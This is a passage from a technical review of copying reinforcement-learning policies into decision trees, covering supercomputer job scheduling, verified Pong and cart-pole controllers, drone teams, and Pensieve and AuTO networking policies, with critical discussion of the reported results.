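The workloads are logs from two machines at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The SP2 log covers 1998 to 2000 on a machine with 128 processors, and the DataStar log covers 2004 to 2005 on one with 1,664. For each machine, Li, Lan and Papka used 10,000 jobs to train the DQN and the tree, and another 2,500 to test them.

At depth 10 or 12, the tree's average wait and slowdown were at most 3% higher than the DQN's on SP2 and at most 5% higher on DataStar. Compared with first come, first served scheduling, the tree reduced both measures by up to 70% on SP2 and up to 36% on DataStar.

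These tests replayed old logs in a simulator, so they can't show how users would respond to the new scheduler. On a live machine, users who noticed that short jobs start sooner might split up long jobs or submit lower time estimates.

First come, first served is also a weak baseline. The tree favours short jobs, so the obvious comparison is with a rule that always runs the shortest job first, but the study omits it. *RLScheduler* (2019) trained a scheduler with a policy-gradient method and compared it with this rule for the same SP2 machine. The figures below are averages over ten random sequences of 1,024 jobs, all with backfilling. Bounded slowdown limits the influence of very short jobs on the slowdown measure.

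| Scheduler | Average bounded slowdown on SP2 |
|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 2,168 |
| First come, first served | 1,595 |
| F1 (a formula fitted to simulations) | 1,098 |
| WFP3 (a hand-written formula) | 1,083 |
| UNICEF (a hand-written formula) | 548 |
| RLScheduler's network | 398 |

Running the shortest job first was worse than first come, first served, so the tree's 70% improvement probably doesn't come from simply putting short jobs first. But UNICEF, which divides a job's waiting time by its running time and the logarithm of its size, beat first come, first served by 66%. The two studies used different measures and job samples, so these figures don't show whether UNICEF would beat the tree. Since a one-line formula can achieve gains of a similar size, a system manager would want to see the two compared before adopting a tree with hundreds of leaves.

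Averages can also hide a few extremely long waits. *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* (2021), an earlier paper from Lan and Papka's group, reports maximum waits for a 21-month log from the supercomputer Theta. The longest wait was 13 days under first come, first served, 20 days under a scheduler trained with Q-learning, and 170 days under a learned scheduler that couldn't reserve nodes for large jobs. The tree study doesn't report maximum waits.

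### A badly chosen reward

The study's best argument for readability is an example in which a tree helped to explain why a reward had failed. The aim was a low average slowdown, and Li, Lan and Papka compared two rewards. Here t is a job's running time, w is the time it has waited so far, and each sum covers all the jobs in the system:

Reward A = −Σ 1 ÷ t

Reward I = −Σ (w + t) ÷ t

Each term in Reward I is a job's slowdown so far, but the scheduler receives the reward repeatedly while a job is in the system, so it is Reward A that adds up to the job's final slowdown. Suppose the scheduler receives the reward once a minute. Under Reward A, a 10-minute job that waits 50 minutes adds 0.1 to the penalty in each of its 60 minutes in the system, for a total of 6, which is exactly its slowdown. Under Reward I, the penalty per minute grows as the job waits, so the total rises roughly with the square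 of the wait. The same job adds about 230 points to the penalty if it waits 50 minutes and about 700 if it waits 100, although its slowdown only rises from 6 to 11. Reward I therefore pushes the scheduler towards clearing old jobs.

The tree copied from the DQN with Reward I split mainly on past waiting time and gave higher scores to jobs that had waited longer, so it behaved much like first come, first served. The tree copied from the DQN with Reward A split mainly on requested running time and favoured short jobs. The DQN with Reward A had average waits and slowdowns up to 66% lower.

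Even without the tree, an engineer would have noticed the poor slowdown, but might not have guessed its cause. Running time also appears in Reward I, so an engineer couldn't tell from the formula alone that waiting time would dominate. The tree, which was used to explain the policy rather than to schedule jobs, showed which input mattered.

The comparison is flawed, though, because only the DQN with Reward I received waiting time as an extra input. The other DQN's tree therefore couldn't have split on it. The reward and the inputs changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Li, Lan and Papka conclude that past waiting time belongs in neither the reward nor the inputs. That seems too strong for the inputs, since WFP3 and UNICEF both use waiting time and beat first come, first served on SP2.

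It is also unclear how much of these trees a person could follow. Both have a depth of 10, so each could contain up to 1,023 tests, but the paper prints only the top two levels, which contain at most three. The top splits show which input accounts for most of the variation in Q-values, but the order of two similar jobs may depend on tests much further down. The researchers interpreted the trees themselves and didn't test them with system managers. With only three or four inputs, they could also have learned a good deal by plotting the network's Q-value against each one.

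### Size and speed

The reductions in tree size are relative to trees grown without the filter, and the tree isn't necessarily smaller than the network. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, each with a score, and 1,023 tests, each with an input and a threshold. It therefore stores about 3,000 numbers, compared with 801 in the network. A full tree of depth 12 stores about 12,000. The actual trees may have far fewer leaves, but a tree stores less than this network only if it has fewer than about 270.

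The tree's advantage in speed looks clearer. On a personal computer with a 2 GHz processor, the DQN took about 0.02 seconds to select a job, and a tree of depth 10 took about 0.0003 seconds, making the tree roughly 67 times faster. However, scoring 20 jobs with the DQN takes about 15,000 multiplications, which would take about 7 millionths of a second even at one per clock cycle. The arithmetic therefore explains less than a thousandth of the DQN's measured time.

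Most of the delay is therefore probably software overhead, though this is an inference. Li, Lan and Papka built their system with TensorFlow, a general-purpose machine-learning library, and each call to it adds a fixed delay. A scheduler that scores 20 jobs one by one may incur that delay 20 times. *RLScheduler* supports this explanation. Its network also runs in TensorFlow, has hidden layers of the same three sizes and fewer than 1,000 weights, and takes 0.0003 seconds to choose among 128 jobs. The tree takes the same time to choose among less than a sixth as many jobs, although *RLScheduler* ran on a server processor. An engineer who only wanted speed could try scoring all the jobs in one call before replacing the network.

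Speed hardly matters for this task. *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* gives 15 to 30 seconds as the time available for a scheduling decision, so the DQN was already about 750 times faster than necessary. A faster policy would mainly shorten simulations.

Replacing a larger Q-network with a tree might save more computation. The Q-network in that 2021 paper takes the status of every node on Theta as input and has about 21 million weights. But training a tree to copy it would mean choosing splits from thousands of inputs, and success with three inputs is little evidence that this would work.

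### Where readable scheduling stands

The closest parallel comes from data-processing clusters, where each job is a network of interdependent tasks. In *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied a policy-gradient scheduler called Decima into decision trees. Their tree takes two candidates and predicts which one Decima would run first, rather than estimating a score for each. The scheduler compares the candidates in pairs and runs the one that wins the most comparisons. Training the tree on the ranking itself avoids the problem of accurate value estimates leading to wrong choices.

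The trees agreed with Decima on 91.8% of choices in the test log. In simulation, the average job finished in 192 seconds with the new scheduler, compared with 199 with Decima. That gain can't be attributed to the trees, because the new scheduler also divided computing capacity equally among jobs. When Hu, Wang and colleagues restored Decima's method of dividing capacity, jobs took significantly longer.

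Their more interesting result is that the trees were easier to repair than Decima. They found ten jobs that Decima handled worse than a simple fair-sharing scheduler did. Further training on these jobs barely helped Decima, but trees retrained on the fair-sharing scheduler's decisions roughly matched that scheduler, in most cases even with a depth of 5 and at most 50 leaves. The retraining raised average completion time on the ordinary workload by only about 1%. This repair requires another scheduler that already handles the difficult cases well.

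More recent projects mostly do without a teacher. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) searches directly for short if-else programs that choose among familiar rules, such as running the shortest operation first. One of these programs has two conditions and three rules, although each condition is a weighted sum of five measurements. The programs outperformed both fixed rules and neural schedulers on standard factory-scheduling problems. *Learning to Score* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using reinforcement learning only to adjust the weights in a scheduler's existing scoring functions. Managers may find that easier to accept because the scheduler keeps its familiar form.

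Language models are readable in a different way, since they can describe their reasoning in words. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) tested 21 of them on a supercomputer scheduling problem. All gave coherent explanations, but the same prompt sometimes produced different schedules, whereas a tree always gives the same score for the same inputs.

Lan and Papka have since co-written *MARS* (Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scheduler that needs no training. It simulates what would happen under different orderings of the queue, searching for up to 15 seconds, and applies the best one found. Managers can change its goal without retraining. In simulations based on year-long logs from Theta and a second supercomputer, Polaris, the version aimed at short waits reduced the 75th-percentile wait by 81% and 55% respectively, compared with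 WFP3, the formula both machines used in production.

The same paper also tests RLScheduler, retrained on a year of Theta jobs, on later logs from both machines. Jobs waited longer under RLScheduler than under any of the fixed rules tested, or under random choices among such rules. The test was a little unfair because RLScheduler had been trained to reduce slowdown, not waiting time. Still, a tree that faithfully copied this network would also have produced long waits.

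In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a simple rule produced by AI had been helping to schedule work across Google's data centres for over a year, and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind says the rule's advantages include being easy to interpret, debug and deploy. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, produced the rule as readable code, so there was no network to copy.

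## Pong and cart-pole: trees checked by proof

Replaying old job logs shows how a scheduling tree handles those jobs, but it can't rule out a bad decision on an untested queue. A proof covers every state in a given range. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER in 2018 largely to make such proofs practical for learned policies. They tested it on the Atari game Pong, their own simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

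### From leaves to linear constraints

Each leaf of a tree is a box of states with one action, so it can be written as inequalities. Suppose waiting adds 2 percentage points to a server's memory use every minute. The claim "memory is below 95%, the tree waits, and a minute later memory is above 95%" is then a short list of linear inequalities. A solver can determine whether any numbers satisfy all of them, and if none do, the event can't happen.

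Many neural networks also consist of linear pieces, because each hidden unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, but the number of pieces is a problem. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on–off combinations, although many never occur, while a tree with 300 leaves has 300 boxes.

This advantage is practical rather than theoretical. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can decide for every tree-controlled system whether it stays safe forever, even when the system is very simple. The problem becomes solvable with a time limit, but the worst cases are still very hard. Unlike a smooth network, a tree can also give very different actions to two almost identical states if a threshold lies between them, so a set of possible states breaks into more and more pieces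 over time.

### Atari Pong: how far the inputs can shift

In Atari Pong, the teacher was a DQN that worked from screen images and had a perfect average score of 21. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a few numbers extracted from the images, such as the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, because it couldn't sensibly split on pixels. They ran VIPER for 80 rounds of ten games each. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both tests and leaves as nodes.

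| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with plain DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point was expensive even for VIPER, which needed a tree six times as large to get from 20 to 21.

Nobody had equations for the Atari game, so Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree always wins. They instead measured its robustness, which is how far all the inputs can shift before the tree changes its action. Suppose a server has 72% memory use and 45 queued requests, and the tree's action is to wait. Another leaf restarts the server when memory use exceeds 80% and the queue exceeds 50. To reach that leaf, memory use would have to rise by 8 and the queue by 5, so its distance is 8, the larger of the two. The robustness is the smallest such distance to any leaf with a different action.

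At five random states, the 769-node tree's robustness ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. The DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

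Reluplex, however, checked a separate policy-gradient network that Bastani and colleagues trained on the tree's inputs for this test, not the DQN. The times therefore compare two kinds of policy rather than a teacher and its copy. The comparison understates the tree's advantage in one respect, because the researchers solved a general optimisation problem for each leaf. For a tree with simple thresholds, finding the distance takes only a few comparisons per leaf, as in the server example.

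Robustness is also a modest property. It shows that a small measurement error won't change the action, but the action may still be wrong.

### The toy Pong proof

To prove something about winning, Bastani and colleagues wrote a version of Pong that replaces the opponent with a wall. The ball bounces around a court 30 units wide and 20 high without losing speed. The game ends if the 8-unit paddle misses the ball at the bottom edge. The state consists of five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The paddle can move left, move right or stay put.

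The teacher was a policy-gradient network that survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games. VIPER copied it into a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves), which also played perfectly.

A tree that survives 250 steps could still lose at step 251. To cover games of any length, Bastani and colleagues used an invariant, a condition that the system keeps returning to. Here, the ball must keep returning to the upper half of the court. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so it needs at most 2 × 20 ÷ 1 = 40 steps to fall the full height and rise again. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again after each return, and the tree never loses.

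A rising ball gets back to the upper half without any help, so the only question is whether the paddle always meets a falling one. Bastani and colleagues gave this question to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 looks for a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s₄₀ that meets three conditions:

- In s₀, the ball is in the upper half and falling.
- Each later state follows from the previous one, according to the action in the tree's leaf and the equations for free flight or a bounce.
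- The ball is not rising in any of the states s₁ to s₄₀.

All three conditions reduce to linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". If no such sequence exists, the proof is complete. If Z3 finds one, it is a specific game that the tree loses. With 16 leaves and 40 steps, there are up to 16⁴⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) leaf sequences, but Z3 can rule out huge numbers of them at once. Each check took under 5 seconds.

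### The missed ball

The first check found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Nothing in the test games had suggested this problem.

The original network doesn't lose from that starting point, so the copying introduced the fault. A tree can therefore match its teacher's perfect score and still make a mistake that the teacher doesn't. Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether the network loses from other starting points, so this doesn't show that it was safer overall.

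They studied the losing game by hand and found two repairs. One added a single test at the top of the tree, which chooses a safer action in a region where the tree's choice was clearly bad. The other left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either one, Z3 found no more losing games, which proved that the repaired system never loses.

The added test is a good repair because it leaves the policy unchanged everywhere else, whereas retraining a network can alter its actions in any state. An engineer could put the same if-statement in front of a network, but the tree mattered because it let a solver find the losing game and then prove that the patch had not created another. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than the policy. On a real machine, the equivalent would be new hardware or a wider safety margin.

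Bastani and colleagues, who invented the method, also had only one fault to repair, in a very small tree. They listed automatic repair as future work.

### Cart-pole: ten steps, then two hundred

In the 2018 cart-pole test, the cart had to move to the right while the pole stayed upright. A three-node tree, with one test and two leaves, matched its policy-gradient teacher's perfect score of 200 steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up from any start where the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are all within 0.05 of zero.

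That proof covers only the first ten steps. It also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for cart-pole that would extend the result to longer runs.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, went much further with the standard task, in which the cart only has to balance the pole. They used VIPER to copy DQNs into 21 trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. Their program follows boxes of states through time. At each step it cuts the boxes along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece according to its action, and encloses the result in a slightly oversized box. The tree is safe if no box ever reaches a state where the pole has tilted too far or the cart has left the track. Because the boxes are oversized, an alarm may be false, so König and colleagues also simulated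 runs from 100 million random starts.

Three of the trees had an average return of at least 490 out of 500, and the program confirmed that all three are safe for ten steps. It could not prove any of the 21 trees safe for 200 steps, and 20 of them failed within that time in simulation. Most of these failures are unsurprising, since 18 of the trees had returns below 490. One high-scoring tree of depth 10 is more worrying because it failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts, so a test of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of them. Neither a high return nor a ten-step proof is good evidence that a tree can balance the pole for 200 steps.

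König and colleagues also automated the repair. Their method traces each failing box back in time and starts half of the new training runs from there. They applied it to trees that they had trained without a teacher, with these results on cart-pole:

| Trees | Average steps proved safe | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 63.8 | 496 |
| Retrained from ordinary starts | at least 85.2 | 477 |
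| Retrained partly from failing boxes | at least 92.7 | 423 |

No tree had a proof covering all 200 steps, mainly because the program ran out of memory, and trees with proofs covering more steps had somewhat lower returns. The method did better on a version of the car in the valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, it produced a tree that provably gets the car out within 200 steps from every permitted start, and the average return rose. Retraining from ordinary starts succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts, so much of the benefit came from training and checking again.

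Balancing is also a weaker requirement than stability, which requires the pole and cart to settle at their resting point. Bastani and colleagues found that neither their network nor their tree was stable, even though both had perfect scores. They obtained a stable tree only by replacing the network with a classical controller that computes its actions from the equations of motion. The new tree had linear formulas in its leaves, and they proved it stable for starts within 0.03 of the resting point. The stability calculation used only the formula in the leaf around that point, so the tree's branches contributed little to the proof.

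All of these safety proofs need equations for the system. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable because such equations exist for most real robots. The cart-pole and Pong proofs also cover the system at only one instant per control step. Such a check would miss a drone that leaves its safe corridor and returns between two steps, an example given by Schilling and colleagues, whose own method covers the time between steps.

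### Drone teams: trees too large to read

In 2026, Farooq and Iqbal used decision trees to stand in for the policy-gradient networks that control a team of drones. These trees are far larger than those for toy Pong and cart-pole. In the simulation, five drones move around a 20 × 20 grid, exchange short coded messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. With the networks in control, the drones succeed 73.8% of the time.

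Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks on only 78.2% of actions. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 inputs by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within radio range. These raised agreement to 97.9% with trees of about 1,800 leaves. Trees of about 4,200 leaves reached 98.3% but took 71% longer to verify.

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into input for PRISM, a tool that computes how likely events are in a model with finitely many states. They checked 18 properties, and the trees met the thresholds for 16, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The trees failed on capturing all three targets in time (43.8%, with 50% required) and on dividing up roles (68.8%, with 75% required). The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

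These results are weaker than the proof for toy Pong. A model of the whole team would be too large, so PRISM analyses two drones at a time and uses statistics from 1,000 simulated runs to represent their neighbours. Farooq and Iqbal then add up the collision probabilities for all the pairs. The sum is a valid upper limit only if each pair's probability is right, and they don't claim that their estimates always err on the safe side.

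Applying the results to the networks is harder still. Farooq and Iqbal derive this limit for a run of H steps, where ε is the share of states in which tree and network disagree:

network's probability of a bad event ≤ tree's probability + H × ε

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the upper limit on the probability of a collision is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The networks were therefore run in 10,000 simulated episodes. Their collision rate was 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%, but they captured all three targets in 48.2% of runs, 4.4 percentage points more often than the trees. This is probably because most disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7% close to a collision.

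The simulations estimate the networks' collision rate directly, so it is unclear how much the trees add if the networks keep making the decisions. The trees' results would be more useful if the trees themselves controlled the drones.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that human auditors read subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes instead of the full trees. These subtrees are made by extracting the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves. They could show an auditor when a drone is likely to collide, but each covers less than 1% of the drone's policy. Farooq and Iqbal also count how often the trees' tests use each input, and the distance to the nearest target is the most common, at 18%. They didn't test whether either summary helps anyone find a fault.

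### Network verification since 2018

The case for copying a network just to verify it has weakened, because tools for verifying networks have become much faster. Reluplex's original test case was 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of the 186 checks originally took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools now complete all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Researchers built one of the three in two months with an AI coding agent.

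Verification of network controllers has improved just as much. In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to prove a network controller stable was to check small regions of states one by one. On their cart-pole tree, this approach covered a region in ten minutes that was 10¹⁵ times smaller than the one their own method covered in 3.9 seconds. At the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 stability claims about a network that controls a simulated drone, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12.

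These tools can still fail on large networks. On a set of image-recognition problems chosen to be difficult, the best tool in the competition solved 63.3%.

Trees may also keep their advantage in proofs that cover many steps. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), Jain, Cascioli and colleagues copied networks into tree ensembles for several planning tasks, including the transport of aircraft parts at Airbus. The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks and performed about as well. That comparison predates the latest tools for verifying networks, so an engineer who has a small network and only wants a proof should now try verifying the network first. This also avoids any faults that copying might introduce.

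## Video streaming and data-centre traffic: speed gained and mistakes inherited

In toy Pong, the tree missed a ball that its teacher didn't. A tree that closely imitates a network will also copy the network's own mistakes. Both this problem and the value of a fast tree are clear in computer networking, where researchers have copied policies that choose the quality of streamed video and schedule traffic inside data centres.

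### Pensieve and AuTO

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates, measured in kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but takes longer to download. The player keeps a buffer of downloaded chunks, and the video stalls if the buffer runs out. The player must choose a bitrate before each download without knowing how fast the connection will be.

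Pensieve, which Mao (2017) introduced, is a neural network that makes this choice. Its usual test video has 4-second chunks at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kbps. The network has 25 inputs, including recent download speeds, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the last bitrate chosen and the amount of video in the buffer. The return is a score for viewing quality, with bitrates in megabits per second:

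quality = (sum of the chunks' bitrates) − 4.3 × (seconds of stalling) − (sum of the changes in bitrate from chunk to chunk)

A one-second stall therefore cancels out a whole chunk at the highest bitrate.

AuTO schedules flows, which are transfers of data from one server to another, to help them finish quickly. One neural network handles long flows individually, choosing a priority, a speed limit and a route for each. Short flows end too soon for individual decisions, so they start with a high priority and lose it as they send more data. A second neural network sets the thresholds at which their priority drops.

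Neither system has a plain Q-network as its teacher. Mao trained Pensieve with an actor-critic method, so its policy network outputs a probability for each bitrate. AuTO's short-flow network outputs thresholds that can take any value, so it has no fixed list of actions to which Q-values could be assigned.

### How Metis copied them

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a framework called Metis to copy both systems into decision trees. Metis largely follows VIPER, including the resampling of states, but the network takes over whenever the tree deviates from the network's usual trajectory.

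VIPER's resampling weights are calculated from a Q-value for every action, but Pensieve doesn't output Q-values. An engineer can estimate each one by adding the immediate reward to the critic's value for the next state. Resampling improved viewing quality on 73% of the recorded connections, with a median improvement of 1.5%. Meng and colleagues regard resampling as optional.

Finally, Metis prunes the tree with CART's penalty on the number of leaves. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning and 200 afterwards. AuTO's two trees kept 2,000 leaves each because its networks have many more inputs, 143 for long flows and 700 for short ones. The short-flow tree is a regression tree, since its outputs are numbers.

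The Pensieve tree's average viewing quality was within 0.6% of the network's on two sets of recorded connections, and AuTO's trees performed within 2% of its networks. By comparison, Pensieve's network had improved on earlier methods by 14%, and AuTO's networks by up to 48%.

The trees matched their teachers less often than these results might suggest. The Pensieve tree chose the same bitrate as the network only 84.3% of the time, and the long-flow tree agreed with its teacher on 93.6% of decisions. The Pensieve tree's errors were small in kbps, so when it disagreed with the network, its choice was often only a step or so away. Downloading one slightly larger chunk does little harm when the buffer is reasonably full.

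### What the speed was worth

Pensieve makes one decision per video chunk, so it doesn't need to be fast. *Primo* (Hu, Nori and colleagues, 2022) timed the network at 19 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible next to a 4-second chunk. The delay that viewers would notice comes before the video starts, because the browser has to download the policy along with the page.

Pensieve added 1,370 kilobytes to the page, so on a 1,200 kbps connection the page took 9.36 seconds longer to load than with a player that always chose the lowest bitrate. The tree added only 60 milliseconds. It also used, on average, a quarter of the extra memory that Pensieve did.

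Nearly all of the 9.36 seconds is download time, since 1,370 kilobytes take about 9.1 seconds at that speed. Hu and colleagues count 111,622 weights in the network, or about 450 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the weights probably account for only a third of the download. Most of the rest is presumably TensorFlow.js, the general-purpose library that runs the network in the browser. Replacing the library with code written for this network and storing each weight in one byte might cut the delay to about a second, so a fair comparison would set the tree against a carefully packaged network.

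The service could also run the network on its own servers, but that costs money for every viewer, which a tree running in the viewer's browser avoids. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning* that a service the size of YouTube, with about 40 million people watching at once, could pay up to millions of dollars a month to run the network this way. They call this an extreme case.

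AuTO's network for long flows takes 62 milliseconds per decision, and many data-centre flows finish before then. The decision tree takes about 2.3 milliseconds, which is 26.8 times faster. On one of the two sets of test traffic, this speed let AuTO make individual decisions for 33% more flows, carrying 46% more data.

Meng and colleagues then used the tree to schedule medium-sized flows too, although its training data contained none. Average completion times fell by 1.5% on one set of traffic and 4.4% on the other, and by up to 8% for medium-sized flows. The tree outperformed the original policy because it could schedule flows that the policy was too slow to handle.

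Some of the 62 milliseconds may be software overhead, as with the supercomputer scheduler. The same tree took 2.3 milliseconds on an ordinary computer but only 9.37 microseconds on a programmable network card, so comparisons can't account for most of the 2.3 milliseconds.

### PiTree and its error bounds

The 2020 paper that estimated YouTube's costs presents PiTree, a simpler way to turn bitrate policies into trees. PiTree runs the DAgger loop without VIPER's weights. To discourage serious mistakes, it fits the tree by minimising the squared difference between the tree's bitrate and the teacher's, so choosing 4,300 kbps when the teacher chose 300 is penalised far more than choosing 750.

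Meng and colleagues tried PiTree on two neural-network teachers, Pensieve and HotDASH, and on a third teacher, RobustMPC, which plans several chunks ahead by solving an optimisation problem. The average loss of viewing quality was under 3% for each. Trees of 100 leaves were enough for the networks, but RobustMPC needed 500. The method evidently works for any slow policy that can label states, including one that involves no learning.

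Pensieve's tree lost quality mainly by choosing slightly lower bitrates, a median of 2.6% below the neural network's. It stalled and switched bitrate a little less. Trees transferred fairly well between sets of recorded connections, keeping a median of over 97% of the quality they achieved on familiar ones. On three real networks, PiTree's copy of RobustMPC had a median quality at least 98% of the original's over more than 50 hours of viewing.

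The paper also gives two theoretical guarantees. The first limits the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the tree's bitrates and the teacher's for a video of T chunks:

typical difference ≤ √((1 + ln T) ÷ T) × (highest bitrate − lowest bitrate)

The test video has 49 chunks, which gives a limit of 0.32 times the range, or about 1,260 kbps. The measured differences were below 0.1 times the range, or 400 kbps. The limit is too loose to reassure an operator because it is larger than the gap between most neighbouring bitrates.

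The formula also leaves out the size of the tree. Suppose a teacher picks 300 kbps half the time and 4,300 kbps the other half. A tree with a single leaf always outputs the same bitrate, so its typical error is at least half the range, however long the video is. The limit can therefore hold only if the tree is large enough to imitate its teacher.

The second guarantee does account for this. After enough rounds of DAgger, with high probability, the tree's average error in the states it reaches is at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as the video gets longer. Meng and colleagues present this bound as reassurance about using the tree in unfamiliar conditions. However, the formula has no term for how much the new connections differ from the training ones, so the tests on unfamiliar recordings are better evidence.

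### The missing bitrates

While examining Pensieve for Metis, Meng and colleagues noticed that it rarely selected 1,200 or 2,850 kbps. This is odd because both are intermediate bitrates, whereas avoiding the highest or lowest might make sense on a given connection.

They tested this with a 1,000-second video on a simulated link fixed at 3,000 kbps. About 2,850 kbps of that was available for video, so the best policy was to choose that bitrate every time. Pensieve did so in only 0.4% of its decisions and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps. The tree copied this behaviour almost exactly.

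Switching between bitrates is a mistake because the formula for viewing quality penalises each change. Ten chunks at 2,850 kbps score 28.5. Six chunks at 1,850 kbps and four at 4,300 kbps use about the same amount of data and score 28.3 before the penalty. Switching up and back once subtracts 4.9, leaving 23.4.

The network's probabilities showed no strong preference in this situation. Meng and colleagues suggest that during training, Pensieve found four bitrates that worked fairly well, kept reinforcing them and stopped trying the other two. A high average return can hide a fault like this. On a 1,300 kbps link, where the missing bitrate was 1,200 kbps, Pensieve scored 0.983 and its tree 0.986. A simple buffer-based rule scored higher, at 1.050, but RobustMPC scored only 0.803.

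Meng and colleagues repaired the tree by duplicating examples of the two missing bitrates until each made up about 1% of the training data, then fitting the tree again. The new tree's viewing quality was about 1% higher on average than the neural network's. On recordings from Norwegian mobile networks, the improvement at the 75th percentile was 4%.

Each leaf outputs a single bitrate, so a bitrate that Pensieve very rarely chose seldom gets its own leaf. Duplicating the examples of that bitrate makes it more likely to get one. The added examples were still Pensieve's own decisions, so the repair could only strengthen good choices that the network already made occasionally. The repaired tree was tested on recorded connections but not on the constant link, so it is unclear whether it stopped switching bitrates there.

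### What reading the tree contributed

Counting the actions in Pensieve's log is enough to find the missing bitrates, without reading the tree. The test on the constant link doesn't need the tree either, only the neural network. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Dethise, Canini and Kandula had already reported the imbalance in 2019.

The tree was more useful for the repair. Pensieve learned by trial and error, so it had no labelled examples to rebalance. An engineer would have had to change the reward and retrain the network for hours or days, without knowing whether that would help. Copying the network creates labelled examples, and a tree can be refitted to them quickly. A small neural network fitted to the same examples would have allowed the same repair, so this advantage comes from the copying rather than from the tree's readability.

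Reading the tree did lead to a different improvement. Its top two levels split on the previous chunk's bitrate, which existing hand-written policies didn't do. Meng and colleagues therefore rewired Pensieve to feed this input directly into the output layer, and retrained it. Viewing quality on test connections rose by 5.1% on average, and training reached the original network's quality 23 hours sooner.

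This is better evidence for readability than the missing bitrates are, and the gain was larger. But the reward uses the previous bitrate to penalise changes, so an engineer might have guessed that it mattered. The experiment compared only the original network and the rewired one, and therefore can't show whether moving some other input would have helped as much.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Metis can't faithfully copy a policy whose network has a recurrent memory. Such a memory carries information from one decision to the next, but an ordinary tree uses only its listed inputs. They also say that the trees' ability to cope with new conditions needs more study, and suggest measuring it in live use.

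They also warn that an interpretation can be wrong, but expect operators to spot the rare errors easily because the trees are concise. That seems optimistic for trees with 200 leaves, let alone 2,000. Hu and colleagues, however, say that the interpretations in Primo are always correct. The disagreement is mostly about whether the tree is meant to make the decisions or to explain the network.

### Primo: 35 leaves

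Primo fits simple models to the kinds of task that engineers have been using neural networks for. It uses VIPER to copy Pensieve, grows a full tree and then searches automatically for the best amount of pruning. The search balances performance against complexity, measured as the number of leaves times the depth.

The resulting tree has 35 leaves and reaches a decision in three to seven tests, so a person could plausibly read all of it. Like the Metis tree, it splits on the previous bitrate in its top two levels. Its third level splits on the amount of video in the buffer. Each decision takes 0.24 milliseconds, about 79 times faster than the network.

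Hu and colleagues compared it with other policies in Pensieve's simulator, using Norwegian and US recordings. Only the Norwegian recordings had also been used to train the models.

| Policy | Viewing quality, Norwegian mobile | Viewing quality, US broadband |
|---|---|---|
| Primo's tree | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Pensieve | 0.934 | 0.776 |
| Metis's tree | 0.889 | 0.746 |
| RobustMPC | 0.860 | 0.949 |
| BOLA (a formula based on the buffer) | 0.787 | 0.806 |
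| Simple buffer rule | 0.639 | 0.672 |

Hu and colleagues found that Metis's tree performed 4.8% worse than Pensieve on the Norwegian recordings, a much larger loss than the 0.6% reported in the original paper. Their version had 547 nodes, 274 of them leaves, so it wasn't exactly the same tree. The size of the loss probably depends on details of the pruning and the data.

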